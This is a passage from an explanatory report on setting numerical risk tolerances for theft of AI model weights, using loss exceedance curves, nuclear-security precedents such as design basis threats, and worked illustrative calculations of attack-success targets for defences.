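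Their example also falls short for theft because RAND's levels don't specify attack success rates, so reaching SL3 does not show that the risk is below 1%. Campos and colleagues accept security levels as a substitute when no continuous measure is available, provided that outsiders audit them. But to calculate the risk, the developer needs a control target stated as the probability that an attack succeeds.

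Researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, have focused on the estimate. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) reviewed companies' thresholds for dangerous hacking abilities and found that they generally lacked explicit probabilities. Many relied on undefined words such as "meaningful" and "material". A few included numbers. The developer Magic set its threshold at a tenfold fall in the cost of certain attacks, and Meta referred to software flaws that human experts would need a month or more to find. OpenAI once proposed a doubling of productivity on hacking tasks but later dropped it.

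Jackson and colleagues propose estimating risk with Bayesian networks, diagrams that show how the probability of each event depends on others. Suppose, for illustration, that there is a 40% chance that attackers have expert-level AI tools, and that an attack succeeds 20% of the time with such tools and 10% without them. The overall chance of success is then 0.4 × 20% + 0.6 × 10% = 14%. If new evidence raises the 40% to 80%, the overall chance rises to 18%. A full network would contain many such links and draw on model tests, incident reports and expert judgement.

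This would help a developer see when attackers' growing ability had pushed its risk above the limit, but not decide where to set the limit. Jackson and colleagues' sample threshold still refers to a "rapid or dramatic shift in the threat landscape", and they concede that it keeps some of the faults they criticise. They describe deciding what is intolerable as a societal problem rather than a statistical one.

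### What developers have published

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray et al., 2025) scored the safety policies of 12 companies on 65 weighted criteria, from 0% for no mention to 100% for an exemplary commitment. One researcher scored most of the criteria, a second scored those on governance, and two others reviewed the results. The median overall score was 18%, and the highest was Anthropic's 34%.

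The next table gives the scores for setting a tolerance and for containment targets, which specify how secure a model must be against theft at each capability level.

| Developer | Setting a risk tolerance | Containment targets in words | Containment targets in numbers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta | 22% | 75% | 0% |
| OpenAI | 16% | 10% | 0% |
| xAI | 13% | 25% | 0% |
| Magic | 9% | 50% | 0% |
| Anthropic | 7% | 50% | 10% |
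| G42 | 7% | 90% | 0% |
| Microsoft | 7% | 50% | 0% |
| Amazon | 7% | 50% | 0% |
| Google DeepMind | 4% | 75% | 50% |
| NVIDIA | 3% | 25% | 0% |
| Naver | 3% | 10% | 0% |
| Cohere | 3% | 25% | 0% |

Meta scored highest on tolerance because it described the catastrophic outcomes it wanted to prevent in each area of risk. All 12 companies scored 0% for a tolerance that put numbers on both severity and probability. Some had put numbers on severity. OpenAI counted harm as severe if it killed or gravely injured thousands of people or did damage worth hundreds of billions of dollars, and xAI used more than 100 deaths or over $1 billion in damage from certain attacks. Neither gave a maximum probability, so no risk estimate could show that they had exceeded their tolerance.

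Google DeepMind scored 50% on numerical containment targets because it cited RAND's security levels and linked them to model capabilities. The score is generous, since those levels are not probabilities. Stelling and colleagues found no policy that set a numerical limit on the chance of theft.

The study covered only published policies, so the companies may do better in private. It also assessed version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy, which the company has since replaced. The scorers were not fully independent, because Campos and two other team members had helped write the framework that supplied the criteria, and their organisation, SaferAI, had helped G42 with its policy. These are good reasons to give little weight to the difference between 7% and 13%. They matter less for the scores of zero, because anyone can check whether a policy contains a probability.

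### The objection that numbers create false precision

Readers may take a figure such as 2% to be more certain than it is. There are few past incidents to learn from, and Koessler and colleagues consider current estimates of AI risk highly unreliable. Jackson and colleagues favour ranges over single estimates partly to avoid false precision. Even ten years without a $20 billion loss would be weak evidence that a developer had kept the annual chance of one to 2%. A developer at that limit would have an 82% chance of avoiding such a loss for ten years, but a developer with a 10% annual chance would still have a 35% chance.

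Most of this objection applies to the estimate, not the tolerance. The developer chooses the tolerance, so it can be exact even when the estimate is uncertain. A driver with an unreliable speedometer should slow down rather than ignore the speed limit, and a developer can likewise leave a margin for error when it compares its estimate with its tolerance.

A board that promises to keep the risk of theft "very low" has implied a numerical limit without stating it. Its members would presumably halt a project if they thought it had a 50% chance of causing a $20 billion loss that year, but not if they thought the chance was one in a million. The limit is the probability in between at which they would change their decision.

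Directors may not have a settled limit in mind, and might draw the line in different places before and after a competitor's release. If so, writing down a number sets their tolerance rather than recording an existing one. This still seems better than letting the limit shift with commercial pressure, but it is a reason to use round figures, since the difference between 2% and 3% means little here. Choosing 2% rather than 20%, however, could determine which defences a developer has to build.

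### The invented developer's tolerance

The invented developer's board adopts four limits on the total losses from thefts in any one year. The figures are illustrative.

| Total losses of at least | Maximum probability per year | Equivalent frequency |
|---|---|---|
| $2 billion | 10% | One year in 10 |
| $20 billion | 2% | One year in 50 |
| $200 billion | 0.2% | One year in 500 |
| $1,000 billion | 0.02% | One year in 5,000 |

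The developer must meet all four limits. Each limit covers every loss above its starting point, so the chance of a $300 billion loss counts towards the first three. Plotted on a graph, the four limits also form a line that the developer can compare with its estimated losses of every size.

Under a single limit at $20 billion, a $20 billion loss and a $1,000 billion loss would have counted as equally bad. Limiting only the average loss would have hidden the difference between frequent small losses and rare disasters. For example, a 10% chance of losing $2 billion and a 0.02% chance of losing $1,000 billion both average $0.2 billion a year. The board is especially cautious about the largest losses, so between the last two rows the permitted probability falls tenfold while the loss grows fivefold.

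Even so, the last limit is lenient by British standards. It allows a $1,000 billion loss once in 5,000 years, and British regulators consider an industrial accident with 50 deaths intolerable at that frequency. If the board valued each life at $10 million, $1,000 billion would correspond to 100,000 deaths, 2,000 times as many as in the accident. The board could reply that it expects mainly financial losses and that the model brings large benefits. That reply would be weak if a thief could use the model to kill many people, and a regulator might reasonably insist on a much lower limit.

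## Reading a loss exceedance curve against the tolerance

The board's tolerance limits losses, but the security team has estimated only the probability of theft. To compare the two, the developer also has to estimate how much harm a theft would do. A loss exceedance curve combines both estimates in one graph. For each size of loss, it shows the probability of losing at least that much in a year.

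### Building the curve

The invented developer's analysts expect any theft to cause one of four losses. Their figures are illustrative and include harm to third parties.

| Total loss | Chance of exactly this loss, given a theft | Chance of at least this loss, given a theft |
|---|---|---|
| $2 billion | 67.5% | 100% |
| $20 billion | 28% | 32.5% |
| $200 billion | 4% | 4.5% |
| $1,000 billion | 0.5% | 0.5% |

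The average loss is about $20 billion. The last column adds up the chances from the bottom row up, so it shows what the curve would look like if a theft were certain.

To allow for the chance of theft, a computer can simulate 10,000 years. At SL4, it draws a random number between 0 and 1 for each year and records a theft if the number is below 0.135. For each theft, it draws another number to choose the loss, so that 67.5% of thefts cost $2 billion, 28% cost $20 billion, and so on. It then counts the years with losses at or above each amount. On average, 1,350 of the 10,000 years include a theft and about 439 include a loss of at least $20 billion, so the curve passes through 13.5% at $2 billion and 4.4% at $20 billion.

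With only four possible losses, multiplying 13.5% by 32.5% gives the same 4.4% without simulation. Simulation becomes useful when the inputs are ranges. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) calculates the risk of AI-assisted attacks from the number of attackers, the number of attempts each makes per year, the chance that each step succeeds and the damage a successful attack causes. Experts give a most likely value and a range for each factor, and the simulation draws new values in every run.

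Some published curves show losses from a single event rather than a whole year. In Tony Martin-Vegue's example for ISACA, an association of IT auditors and security managers, a ransomware attack has a 60% chance of costing more than $20 million if it occurs. The equivalent curve for the invented developer starts at 100% whatever its defences, so comparing it with annual limits would rule out even SL5.

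### Origins in nuclear and industrial safety

The British nuclear expert F. R. Farmer proposed a forerunner of this method in 1967. Regulators at the time required reactors to withstand a fixed list of accidents, which Farmer thought arbitrary, according to *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study* by the NRC historian Thomas Wellock (2021). Farmer plotted the probability of accidents against the amount of radioactive iodine they would release, and drew a limit across the graph. He believed the public minded one large accident more than many small ones, so he bent the line to make the limit stricter for catastrophes.

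Farmer's limit applied to each accident separately. Munera and Yadigaroglu (1986) distinguish limits of this kind from limits on cumulative curves. Under a per-accident limit, an analyst could split one accident into ten variants, each a tenth as likely, and bring every variant below the line, whereas a cumulative curve adds the variants back together.

The American government applied the approach on a much larger scale in its 1975 Reactor Safety Study (WASH-1400). Norman Rasmussen, a nuclear engineer at MIT, led nearly 60 experts who traced how component failures could combine to cause a disaster. The study's graphs showed how often reactor accidents would kill at least a given number of people, alongside the same figures for air crashes and dam failures. Safety engineers call such graphs FN curves, for frequency and number of deaths.

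Critics attacked the study's risk comparisons and incomplete data, and the NRC disavowed the executive summary. The study's reputation recovered after the Three Mile Island accident because it had identified safety weaknesses that led to the accident. This suggests that building a curve can reveal where a system is weak even if the curve's probabilities are unreliable.

*On The Quantitative Definition of Risk* (Kaplan and Garrick, 1981) sets out the general theory. An analyst lists the possible scenarios with their probabilities and damage, sorts them by damage, and adds up the probabilities starting from the worst. The totals form a staircase, which the analyst can smooth into a curve. Kaplan and Garrick objected to defining risk as probability times consequence, because that would equate a rare disaster with a frequent minor accident. They considered the risk to be the whole curve rather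 than its average.

Other industries adopted similar methods. In the 1970s, Britain's Health and Safety Executive (HSE) studied the refineries and storage sites around Canvey Island, on the Thames. According to HSE's *The Tolerability of Risk from Nuclear Power Stations* (1992), the resulting improvements cut the calculated chance of an accident with more than 1,500 casualties to about one in 5,000 a year.

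Cybersecurity teams commonly rated risks as low, medium or high on a coloured grid. *How to Measure Anything in Cybersecurity Risk* (Hubbard and Seiersen, 2016) proposed replacing the grid with a loss exceedance curve. Experts estimate the probability of each kind of incident and give a range that they are 90% sure contains the loss. A simulation then uses these estimates to produce the curve, which can combine many risks. The grid's ratings can't be combined in this way because there is no rule for how many medium risks equal a high one.

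Hubbard and Seiersen draw three curves on one graph. The inherent risk curve shows the risk with only the basic controls that it would be negligent to leave out, the residual risk curve shows the risk after adding the controls under consideration, and the tolerance curve shows the most risk that management will accept. The risk is acceptable if the residual curve lies on or below the tolerance curve at every point.

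### The invented developer's curves

In the example, SL3 gives the inherent risk curve, and SL4 and SL5 give two possible residual risk curves. The next table compares the curves with the board's limits. All the figures are illustrative.

| Total losses of at least | Board's limit | SL3 | SL4 | SL5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $2 billion | 10% | 38.1% | 13.5% | 3.25% |
| $20 billion | 2% | 12.4% | 4.4% | 1.06% |
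| $200 billion | 0.2% | 1.7% | 0.61% | 0.15% |
| $1,000 billion | 0.02% | 0.19% | 0.068% | 0.016% |

Only SL5 is below the tolerance at every point. SL4 exceeds it everywhere, and by more as the losses grow. Under SL4, the chance of losing at least $2 billion is about a third above the tolerance, and the chance of losing at least $1,000 billion is more than three times the tolerance. SL5 also has less room at the top of the scale, where its probability is 81% of the tolerance, compared with 33% at $2 billion.

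These figures leave out any second theft in the same year. At SL3, two or more thefts would occur in 8.4% of years, and if each caused a separate loss, the chance of at least one loss of $20 billion or more would be 14.4% instead of 12.4%. At SL5, a second theft would occur in about one year in 1,900, so the simplification hardly affects the SL5 result, which matters most. A second theft of the same model might also add little harm if the first thief had already spread copies.

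### Deriving the theft ceiling

The developer can also work backwards from the tolerance to the highest acceptable probability of theft. It divides each limit by the chance of at least that loss, given a theft:

- At $2 billion, 10% ÷ 100% = 10%
- At $20 billion, 2% ÷ 32.5% = 6.2%
- At $200 billion, 0.2% ÷ 4.5% = 4.4%
- At $1,000 billion, 0.02% ÷ 0.5% = 4%

All four limits apply, so the hypothetical developer must keep its annual theft probability at or below the lowest result, which is 4%. The probability is 13.5% at SL4, far above that ceiling, and 3.25% at SL5, which meets it.

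The worst loss determines the ceiling partly because the board is especially cautious about it. *Safety Standards*, part of a TU Delft textbook, calls a limit risk neutral if it allows a loss ten times as large to occur one tenth as often. The board's limits are more lenient than risk neutral between $2 billion and $20 billion, neutral between $20 billion and $200 billion, and stricter above $200 billion.

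The ceiling therefore depends heavily on the estimated 0.5% chance of the worst loss. If the analysts double that estimate to 1%, taking the extra half point from the $200 billion outcome, the ceiling falls to 2% and SL5 no longer meets it. If they halve it to 0.25% and move the difference to the $200 billion outcome, the limit at $1,000 billion would allow an 8% chance of theft, but the ceiling rises only to 4.4% because the limit at $200 billion is now the stricter one. Doubling the estimate therefore lowers the ceiling by much more than halving it raises the ceiling.

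SL5 fails if the chance of the worst loss is above about 0.62%, and no expert could reliably tell 0.5% from 0.62%. The developer should treat 4% as a working figure and revisit it whenever its view of the worst case changes.

The calculation also assumes that losses do not depend on who steals the model. But as defences improve, OC5 attackers make up a larger share of thefts. A state might keep the weights secret, which would prevent criminals from using them, or it might use the model in a war. Better defences could therefore make the average theft less or more harmful, so a careful developer would estimate losses separately for each class of attacker.

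### The weakness of judging by one point

The theft ceiling depends only on the point where the curve comes closest to its limit or, if it crosses the limit, exceeds it by the most. *What Is Wrong with Criterion FN‐Lines for Judging the Tolerability of Risk?* (Evans and Verlander, 1997) argues that relying on this one point makes such limits inconsistent and unreasonable.

*FN-criterion lines, criticism by Evans and Verlander* (Evans and Høj, 2023) restates a counterexample involving two systems. One has an accident that kills 10 people once every ten years, and the other has an accident that kills 100 people once a century. The limit for each system allows accidents with at least *n* deaths no more than 1/*n* times a year, so both are exactly at the limit. If an analyst combines the two systems and adds their limits together, a consistent criterion would put the result exactly at the combined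 limit too. But the combined risk reaches only 55% of that limit at its worst point, so the pair appears to have plenty of room for more risk.

The same thing could happen if a developer gave each of its models a separate tolerance. The invented board avoids this by setting one tolerance for all thefts in a year. It still has the other problem, because once the limit at $1,000 billion binds, making $20 billion losses less likely does not help the developer meet the tolerance.

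Evans and Verlander would minimise expected disutility, a weighted average of harm that can count one huge loss as worse than many small losses with the same total. The average uses the whole curve, but someone has to choose the weights, which may be harder for a board than choosing a few limits. The developer could combine the two methods by rejecting any defences whose curve exceeds the limits, then using the weighted average to choose among the rest.

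### Average losses and private losses

The average loss equals the area under the curve, as TU Delft's *Risk Curve* explains, so curves with very different shapes can have the same average. If every theft cost $20 billion, the invented developer's average would be unchanged, but its ceiling would fall from 4% to 2%. If 1.8% of thefts cost $1,000 billion and the rest cost $2 billion, the average would again be about $20 billion, but the ceiling would be 1.1%.

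Judging by the average is an easy mistake because averages are convenient for comparing policies. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) compares the estimated average annual harm from AI-assisted attacks with the $1 billion threshold in California's SB 53, though it acknowledges that the law's figure refers to a single incident. By the same comparison, the invented developer at SL5 would seem safe because its average loss is $0.65 billion a year, even though every theft in the example costs at least $2 billion.

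Corporate risk managers also use averages. *From Measurement to Management* (Freund, 2024) describes a company with an average cyber loss of $8.56 million and a risk appetite of $5 million, or about 0.1% of its revenue. The company closes the gap with better controls. It also has a 1% chance of losing about $80 million, which it covers with insurance and money set aside. This approach is reasonable for a company's own losses, but a developer's savings would not prevent an attack on a hospital with a stolen model, and the harm the hospital can bear does not grow with the developer's revenue.

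Plotting only the developer's own losses would make the risk look much smaller. If the invented developer bears a tenth of every loss, then at SL4 it has a 4.4% chance of losing at least $2 billion and a 0.61% chance of losing at least $20 billion. Its own losses never reach $200 billion, so SL4 passes every test. The theft ceiling rises from 4% to 30.8%.

### Simulated disasters are not data

A smooth curve can make rare disasters look as well understood as common incidents. Some curves are based on records, such as those in HSE's *Transport fatal accidents and FN-curves*, which covers British transport accidents from 1967 to 2001. No comparable record exists for theft of model weights. RAND counted one or two leaks of leading models, but the *International AI Safety Report 2026* reports no confirmed, publicly documented theft as of December 2025. A curve for weight theft therefore comes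 entirely from judgement, and its upper end is the hardest part to check. For example, the invented developer expects a $1,000 billion loss about once in 6,200 years at SL5.

The simulation itself can mislead at this end of the curve. A run of 10,000 simulated years at SL5 contains 1.6 losses of $1,000 billion on average. About one run in five contains none, which makes the worst case look impossible, while slightly more than one in five contains at least three, which makes SL5 appear to break the board's limit. Hubbard and Seiersen recommend simulating more years, and a million would nearly eliminate this problem, but it would not make the 0.5% estimate more accurate.

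The curve also depends on the distribution used to model an expert's range. Hubbard and Seiersen usually use a lognormal distribution, which allows for a few very large losses. They warn that a range from $1,000 to $10 million produces a 1% chance of losing more than $67 million, and suggest reconsidering the range or capping the loss if that seems too high. An expert who meant $10 million as the worst case would have unintentionally assigned some probability to much larger losses.

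Wellock describes how badly calculations of rare events can go wrong. In a dispute over whether a reactor might fail to shut down after a foreseeable fault, General Electric put the chance at less than one in 400 trillion, while other experts' estimates ranged from one in 100 to one in 10,000. They disagreed partly about common causes of failure, such as a manufacturing defect that disables several backup systems at once.

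An analyst may also leave out the worst scenario because nobody has thought of it. Kaplan and Garrick suggest assigning a probability to an "other" category for such scenarios. If the invented developer added a 0.3% chance of some unforeseen $1,000 billion loss, its theft ceiling would fall to 2.5%. The 0.3% would be a guess, but leaving the category out would assume a probability of zero.

### Using deaths or lost lead time instead of money

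Analysts may omit harms that are difficult to price. Anterola and colleagues start from an estimate that cybercrime costs about $500 billion a year, which excludes stolen intellectual property and damaged reputations because they are hard to measure. If a developer made the same omissions, its curve would leave out some of the main effects of the theft of a model.

A curve measured in deaths is better when the main danger is that a thief could use the model to make a biological weapon or attack a hospital. Deaths can also be converted to money, but the result then depends heavily on the value assigned to a life. Halving that value from $10 million to $5 million would cut the loss from an attack with 100,000 deaths from $1,000 billion to $500 billion. The board's nearest limit, at $200 billion, would then permit the attack ten times as often, even though it would kill the same number of people.

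Deaths are also an incomplete measure. HSE points out that a fatal cancer from radiation typically shortens life by about 15 years and a fatal accident by about 35. It would prefer a table of the possible outcomes, each with its own probability, to a single weighted total. A developer can apply this idea by drawing a separate curve for each type of consequence, an option that the National Academies' *The Waste Isolation Pilot Plant* (1996), a study of an American nuclear waste site, allows for.

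If the main concern is that a rival country will get the model, months of lost lead time may be a more informative measure of loss than money or deaths. According to *AI Security Priorities* (2026), stolen weights could erase years of technological advantage. Suppose a rival could match the invented developer's model in two years without stealing it. A theft today would shorten the developer's lead by 24 months, and a theft 18 months from now would shorten it by six. The theft rates for SL4 and SL5 then give the following curve for the model's two-year lifetime.

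| Lead time lost | SL4 | SL5 |
|---|---|---|
| At least 6 months | 19.5% | 4.8% |
| At least 12 months | 13.5% | 3.25% |
| At least 18 months | 7.0% | 1.6% |

The curve shows that defences are most valuable while the model is new, which the annual figures don't show. But the value of a month's lead can vary. *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) notes that the cost of training a model of a given ability falls rapidly, and that a thief may have to spend far more on running the model at scale than it cost to train. A government might also value its country's lead, while people elsewhere would not count losing it as a harm.

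A developer that uses several curves needs a tolerance for each, and the lowest theft ceiling applies. If the hypothetical board also set a 5% limit on the chance of losing at least 12 months of lead, the probability of theft in the model's first year could not exceed 5%. The 4% ceiling from the dollar curve would still apply because it is stricter.

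## Deriving the attack-success probability the defences must achieve

A security team cannot build to a specification of "no more than a 4% chance of theft a year", because that probability depends partly on how many attackers try. The team can influence the attack-success probability, so the developer has to convert the annual ceiling into a maximum success probability for each operation. To do this, the developer reverses the earlier calculation, which derived the annual theft probability from the number of attempts and their success rates.

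### From the annual ceiling to a target per operation

The first step converts the 4% ceiling from a probability to a rate, L, which the developer can divide among attackers. Setting 1 − exp(−L) to 0.04 and solving for L gives:

L = −ln(1 − 0.04) = 0.0408

The invented developer can therefore tolerate an average of 0.0408 successful thefts a year, or about one every 25 years. It divides this allowance among the classes of attacker, then divides each class's part by the number of operations it expects from that class:

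Target per operation = share × 0.0408 ÷ operations per year

The shares here, like the developer's other figures, are illustrative.

| Class | Share of the allowance | Permitted thefts a year | Expected operations a year | Highest success probability per operation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC3 | 10% | 0.0041 | 3 | 0.14% |
| OC4 | 40% | 0.0163 | 2 | 0.82% |
| OC5 | 50% | 0.0204 | 0.2 | 10.2% |

The target for the most dangerous attackers is the loosest, 75 times as high as the target for criminals and insiders, because the developer expects only one OC5 operation every five years. Even so, holding a thousand-person state operation to one success in ten is probably harder than holding a criminal syndicate to one in 735.

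### Choosing the shares

The ceiling limits only the total risk, so the developer has to choose how to split it among OC3, OC4 and OC5 operations. Equal shares are the simplest choice and give target success probabilities of 0.45%, 0.68% and 6.8% respectively, but nothing about the attackers justifies giving each category a third. At SL5, the developer expects OC5 operations to succeed 10% of the time, which exceeds the 6.8% target even though the total annual risk, 3.25%, is below the ceiling. A developer in that position should change the shares before it buys more security.

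A second method gives smaller shares to the attackers whose thefts would do more harm. Suppose a theft by an OC5 attacker is three times as likely to end in the worst loss as a theft by anyone else. Shares in inverse proportion to harm would be 14% for OC5 and 43% for each of the other two groups, and the OC5 target would fall from 10.2% to 2.9%. This method concentrates effort on preventing the most harmful thefts, but it ignores whether anyone can build defences that good.

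The third method chooses the split that minimises the total cost of defence. Suppose that halving the success probability always costs $100 million a year for OC3, $400 million for OC4 and $500 million for OC5. The cheapest shares are then proportional to these costs, at 10%, 40% and 50%. At those shares, halving OC5's success probability would remove 25% of all thefts for $500 million, halving OC4's would remove 20% for $400 million, and halving OC3's would remove 5% for $100 million. Each option costs $20 million per percentage point removed, so the developer gains nothing by moving money from one to another. Equal shares would cost about $224 million a year more for the same annual theft probability.

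Minimising cost seems the best of the three, and it can take account of harm by counting each OC5 theft as three. Its weakness is that security measures aren't priced separately for each attacker. A network with no outside connection hinders both criminals and states, so a developer that pays for one to defend against OC5 gets much of its OC3 protection at no extra cost. The overlap is incomplete because OC3 includes insiders, who may already be inside the network. In practice, a developer would use the shares to set initial targets, design a security posture around them, and then check the total.

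### The nuclear equation

Protecting nuclear material from armed thieves and saboteurs is the closest precedent for this calculation. Whitehead, Potter and O'Connor (2007), in *Nuclear Power Plant Security Assessment Technical Manual*, written at the American government's Sandia National Laboratories, give the risk as:

Risk = frequency of attack × [1 − (probability of interruption × probability of neutralisation)] × consequence

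Interruption means guards reach the attackers in time to stop them finishing. Neutralisation means the guards then defeat them. The system's effectiveness is the product of the two probabilities, and one minus the effectiveness corresponds to the attack-success probability. If guards have a 90% chance of arriving in time and an 80% chance of winning once they arrive, the system is 72% effective and 28% of attacks succeed.

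To meet its OC4 target of 0.82%, the invented developer would need defences that are 99.18% effective. If those defences depended on detecting an intruder in time and then shutting the intruder out, both steps would have to work, so each would have to be more reliable than the defences as a whole. If the two steps were equally reliable, each would have to work 99.6% of the time.

The definition of success also affects the probability. Whitehead and colleagues describe a guard and an attacker who exchange shots, each with a 50% chance of hitting, until at least one of them is dead. The guard's side wins two-thirds of these fights because a round in which both die counts as a win. That is reasonable if the aim is to protect the plant, but the guard survives only one-third of the fights.

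The frequency of attack is the weak point in the equation. Whitehead and colleagues call it "very difficult to determine" and doubt that past history is a good guide. Designers therefore usually assume that an attack takes place and work with what the manual calls conditional risk, the risk given an attack:

Conditional risk = [1 − (probability of interruption × probability of neutralisation)] × consequence

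They then focus on making the system as effective as possible. If the conditional risk is still too high, they strengthen the weakest areas and recalculate it.

### The design basis threat

Assuming an attack also requires specifying the attacker, since a fence that stops a burglar won't stop an army. Nuclear regulators do this with a design basis threat, a description of the adversary that a plant's defences must be able to defeat. The NRC has had such descriptions in its rules since 1979. The rule requires plants to defend against the adversary with "high assurance" but gives no percentage.

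*National Nuclear Security Threat Assessment, Design Basis Threats and Representative Threat Statements* (2021), from the United Nations' nuclear agency, the IAEA, sets out how a government can write an official threat description. Officials first list the adversaries capable of causing unacceptable harm, and may then drop those with neither the motive nor the intention to cause it. They must ignore the plant's existing defences at this stage, because an operator might later remove a defence that the official description no longer seemed to require. They then combine the remaining adversaries into realistic types, adjust these for policy reasons such as caution or cost, and adapt them to particular sites. Where the regulator sets performance requirements instead of prescribing measures, each operator turns the description into attack scenarios and designs defences against them, and the regulator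 evaluates the result.

This procedure still depends on the likelihood of attack, but it replaces a frequency with a yes-or-no decision about whether an adversary is credible enough to include. That decision is easier than estimating, say, 0.2 attacks a year, but it can hide a risk tolerance. The IAEA accepts that weighing costs and benefits may lead a government to assume a less capable adversary. The plant may then meet its requirement in full while the public bears the risk of attack by more capable adversaries.

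The American rule shows how contentious the choice can be. The NRC's *Design Basis Threat* (2007), which revised the requirements after the attacks of 11 September 2001, sets the standard as the largest adversary that a private security force can reasonably be expected to defend against. Several members of the public objected that the rule did not require plants to withstand 19 attackers, the number of hijackers. The NRC replied that two official American reports differed on whether there had been four separate hijackings or a single act by four teams. Other critics suspected that "reasonably" meant "affordably". The NRC denied this, noting that the law forbids it to consider cost when deciding what protection is adequate, and cited the legal limits on private guards' weapons.

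*Empirical Risk Analysis Methodology for Adversarial Threats against Critical Infrastructure* argues, from experience with water systems, that methods built on a description of the adversary do not adequately assess how a facility would fare in an unexpected attack. RAND's classes are less exposed to this problem because they define attackers by resources rather than by a particular plan. But a developer that meets its target against the OC4 operations it imagined could still fail against one it did not anticipate.

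A requirement must specify both the adversary and the outcome to prevent. The NRC's *Modernizing Security Requirements* (June 2026) proposed moving further from prescribed measures towards risk-informed performance criteria, with estimated savings of $561 million to $1.01 billion over 30 years. The Union of Concerned Scientists, an American advocacy group, responded in *US Nuclear Power Plant Vulnerability to Terrorism Exacerbated by Sweeping Proposed Changes* (2026) that guards would no longer have to prevent some attacks that released more radiation than the Three Mile Island accident. The NRC maintains that plants would remain adequately protected. If the critics are right, the rules could require much weaker defences against the same official adversary.

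RAND's security levels closely resemble design basis threats. Each level specifies an adversary, such as OC3 for SL3, but requires defences that would "likely thwart" it, where a design basis threat requires "high assurance". The backward calculation gives the attack-success probability that "likely thwart" leaves unspecified.

A rule dating from 1967, when officials worried that Cuba might attack reactors in Florida, exempts American nuclear plants from defending against "enemies of the State". The IAEA likewise recommends that the government take the main responsibility for defending against attackers above a capability threshold. OC5 operations, at the top of the scale, would exceed almost any such threshold. A private company has no intelligence service, so there is a good case for public help.

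The calculation should still include OC5, because at SL4 the invented developer's risk from OC5 alone is 6.8% a year, which is above the 4% ceiling. If a government takes over part of the defence, the 10.2% target should apply to the company's and government's combined defences.

### What changes when the target is data

Unlike stealing nuclear material, copying a model leaves the original in place, so the theft may go unnoticed. RAND reports that most advanced, persistent intruders remain in a network for years before being discovered. For a developer, the probability of interruption therefore has to mean the chance of detecting the intruder before the copy is complete. If monitoring eventually catches 90% of intruders but half of those have already taken the weights, the probability of interruption is 45%.

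Leading models take up terabytes, and RAND expects their size to make copying easier to notice or prevent. Copying a two-terabyte file out at 10 megabytes a second would take about 56 hours, which might be long enough for someone to cut the connection.

Whitehead and colleagues include pursuit and recovery among a guard force's options, but a developer has no equivalent once a copy of the weights is out. Wyss, Darby and Walter, also at Sandia, developed a method for infrastructure that combines physical and computer security and takes into account a facility's recovery before an attack has serious consequences. For example, a water company may be able to restore its pumps before the taps run dry. A developer should not reduce its estimated probability of a successful attack to account for recovery, because retrieving one stolen copy doesn't rule out others. It also has to change the Sandia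 manual's definition of a win, in which guards win if the attackers give up and flee, so that a hacker who flees with the weights counts as having succeeded.

A failed cyberattack is also easier to repeat than a failed armed robbery, because the hackers can often try again the next day, while the robbers may be dead or in prison. RAND adds that states maintain tools and infrastructure for many operations, so one more attack costs much less than building the capability.

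The developer must therefore define what counts as one operation. Its OC4 target of 0.82% applies to a whole campaign, which may last a year. If the campaign includes 50 independent attempts to get in, each attempt can have a success probability of only about 0.016%, or one in 6,100. An engineer who applied 0.82% to each attempt would allow the campaign to succeed about a third of the time.

### Targets for single layers

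Most defences have several layers, and an attacker has to get through all of them. If the layers fail independently, the developer multiplies the chances of getting through each one. With three equally strong layers, the most that each can let through is the cube root of the overall target:

- For OC3, the cube root of 0.14% is about 11%, so each layer must stop 89% of operations.
- For OC4, the cube root of 0.82% is about 20%, so each layer must stop 80%.
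- For OC5, the cube root of 10.2% is about 47%, so each layer must stop 53%.

These numbers are encouraging because no layer has to be close to perfect. Three layers that each stop 90% of the operations that reach them would let through 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.1% of operations, which would meet even the OC3 target.

Now suppose that in 2% of operations the attacker has found a flaw that defeats all three layers at once. It might be a bug in software that every layer uses, or an administrator's password that opens all of them. The chance of success becomes:

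0.02 + 0.98 × 0.001 = 2.1%

This is 21 times the original estimate and more than twice the OC4 target, although every layer stops 90% of operations when the flaw is absent. Nearly all the remaining risk comes from the flaw. A fourth layer with the same weakness would reduce the total only from 2.10% to 2.01%, whereas one that stopped 90% of operations and did not share the weakness would reduce it to 0.21%.

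A developer should therefore set a target for shared weaknesses as well as for individual layers. With these three layers, the shared flaw must be present in no more than 0.72% of OC4 operations and 0.036% of OC3 operations. A developer probably could not demonstrate the second figure, which is about one in 2,800. Adding a layer of a different kind is usually more realistic than proving that the existing layers share almost no weaknesses.

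Some routes avoid the layers altogether. RAND identifies 38 ways to attack model weights, including finding an extra copy stored less securely. The 0.82% applies to the whole system and attackers can switch routes, so the developer has to calculate it for the weakest route rather than the one with the most layers.

### Requirements per attack and per year

The targets per operation are only as reliable as the attempt rates used to derive them, which the developer hardly knows. RAND found that experts disagreed even more about which attackers use particular methods, and how often, than about what is feasible. It also warns that counting detected operations would systematically underestimate how frequent advanced attacks are. Public figures help little. RAND cites a press report that American spy agencies carried out 231 cyber operations in 2011, but that total doesn't show how many were top-priority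 or how many targeted companies.

The next table shows what happens to the invented developer if its attempt rates are wrong by a factor of ten in either direction.

| Operations a year (OC3, OC4, OC5) | Annual theft probability if defences exactly meet the original targets | Targets that would give 4% a year (OC3, OC4, OC5) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3, 0.2, 0.02 | 0.4% | 1.4%, 8.2%, no limit |
| 3, 2, 0.2 | 4% | 0.14%, 0.82%, 10.2% |
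| 30, 20, 2 | 33.5% | 0.014%, 0.082%, 1.0% |

One response is to follow the nuclear regulators and drop the attempt rate. The requirement would then be that, given an OC4 operation, the chance of theft must not exceed 0.82%. Engineers can design for this, testers can look for evidence that the defences achieve it, and nobody can make it easier to meet by deciding that attacks are rare. The IAEA suggests considering a design basis threat even for less dangerous material when the data on threats are too uncertain, or when a highly capable adversary's intentions are unknown. Both conditions apply to state theft of AI models.

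The first row of the table gives another reason to set a conditional requirement. If OC5 attacked only once in 50 years, it would stay within its share of the allowance even if every attack succeeded, so the developer could meet its annual ceiling with no defence against OC5. The arithmetic is correct, but relying on it would be reckless when the attempt rate is little better than a guess.

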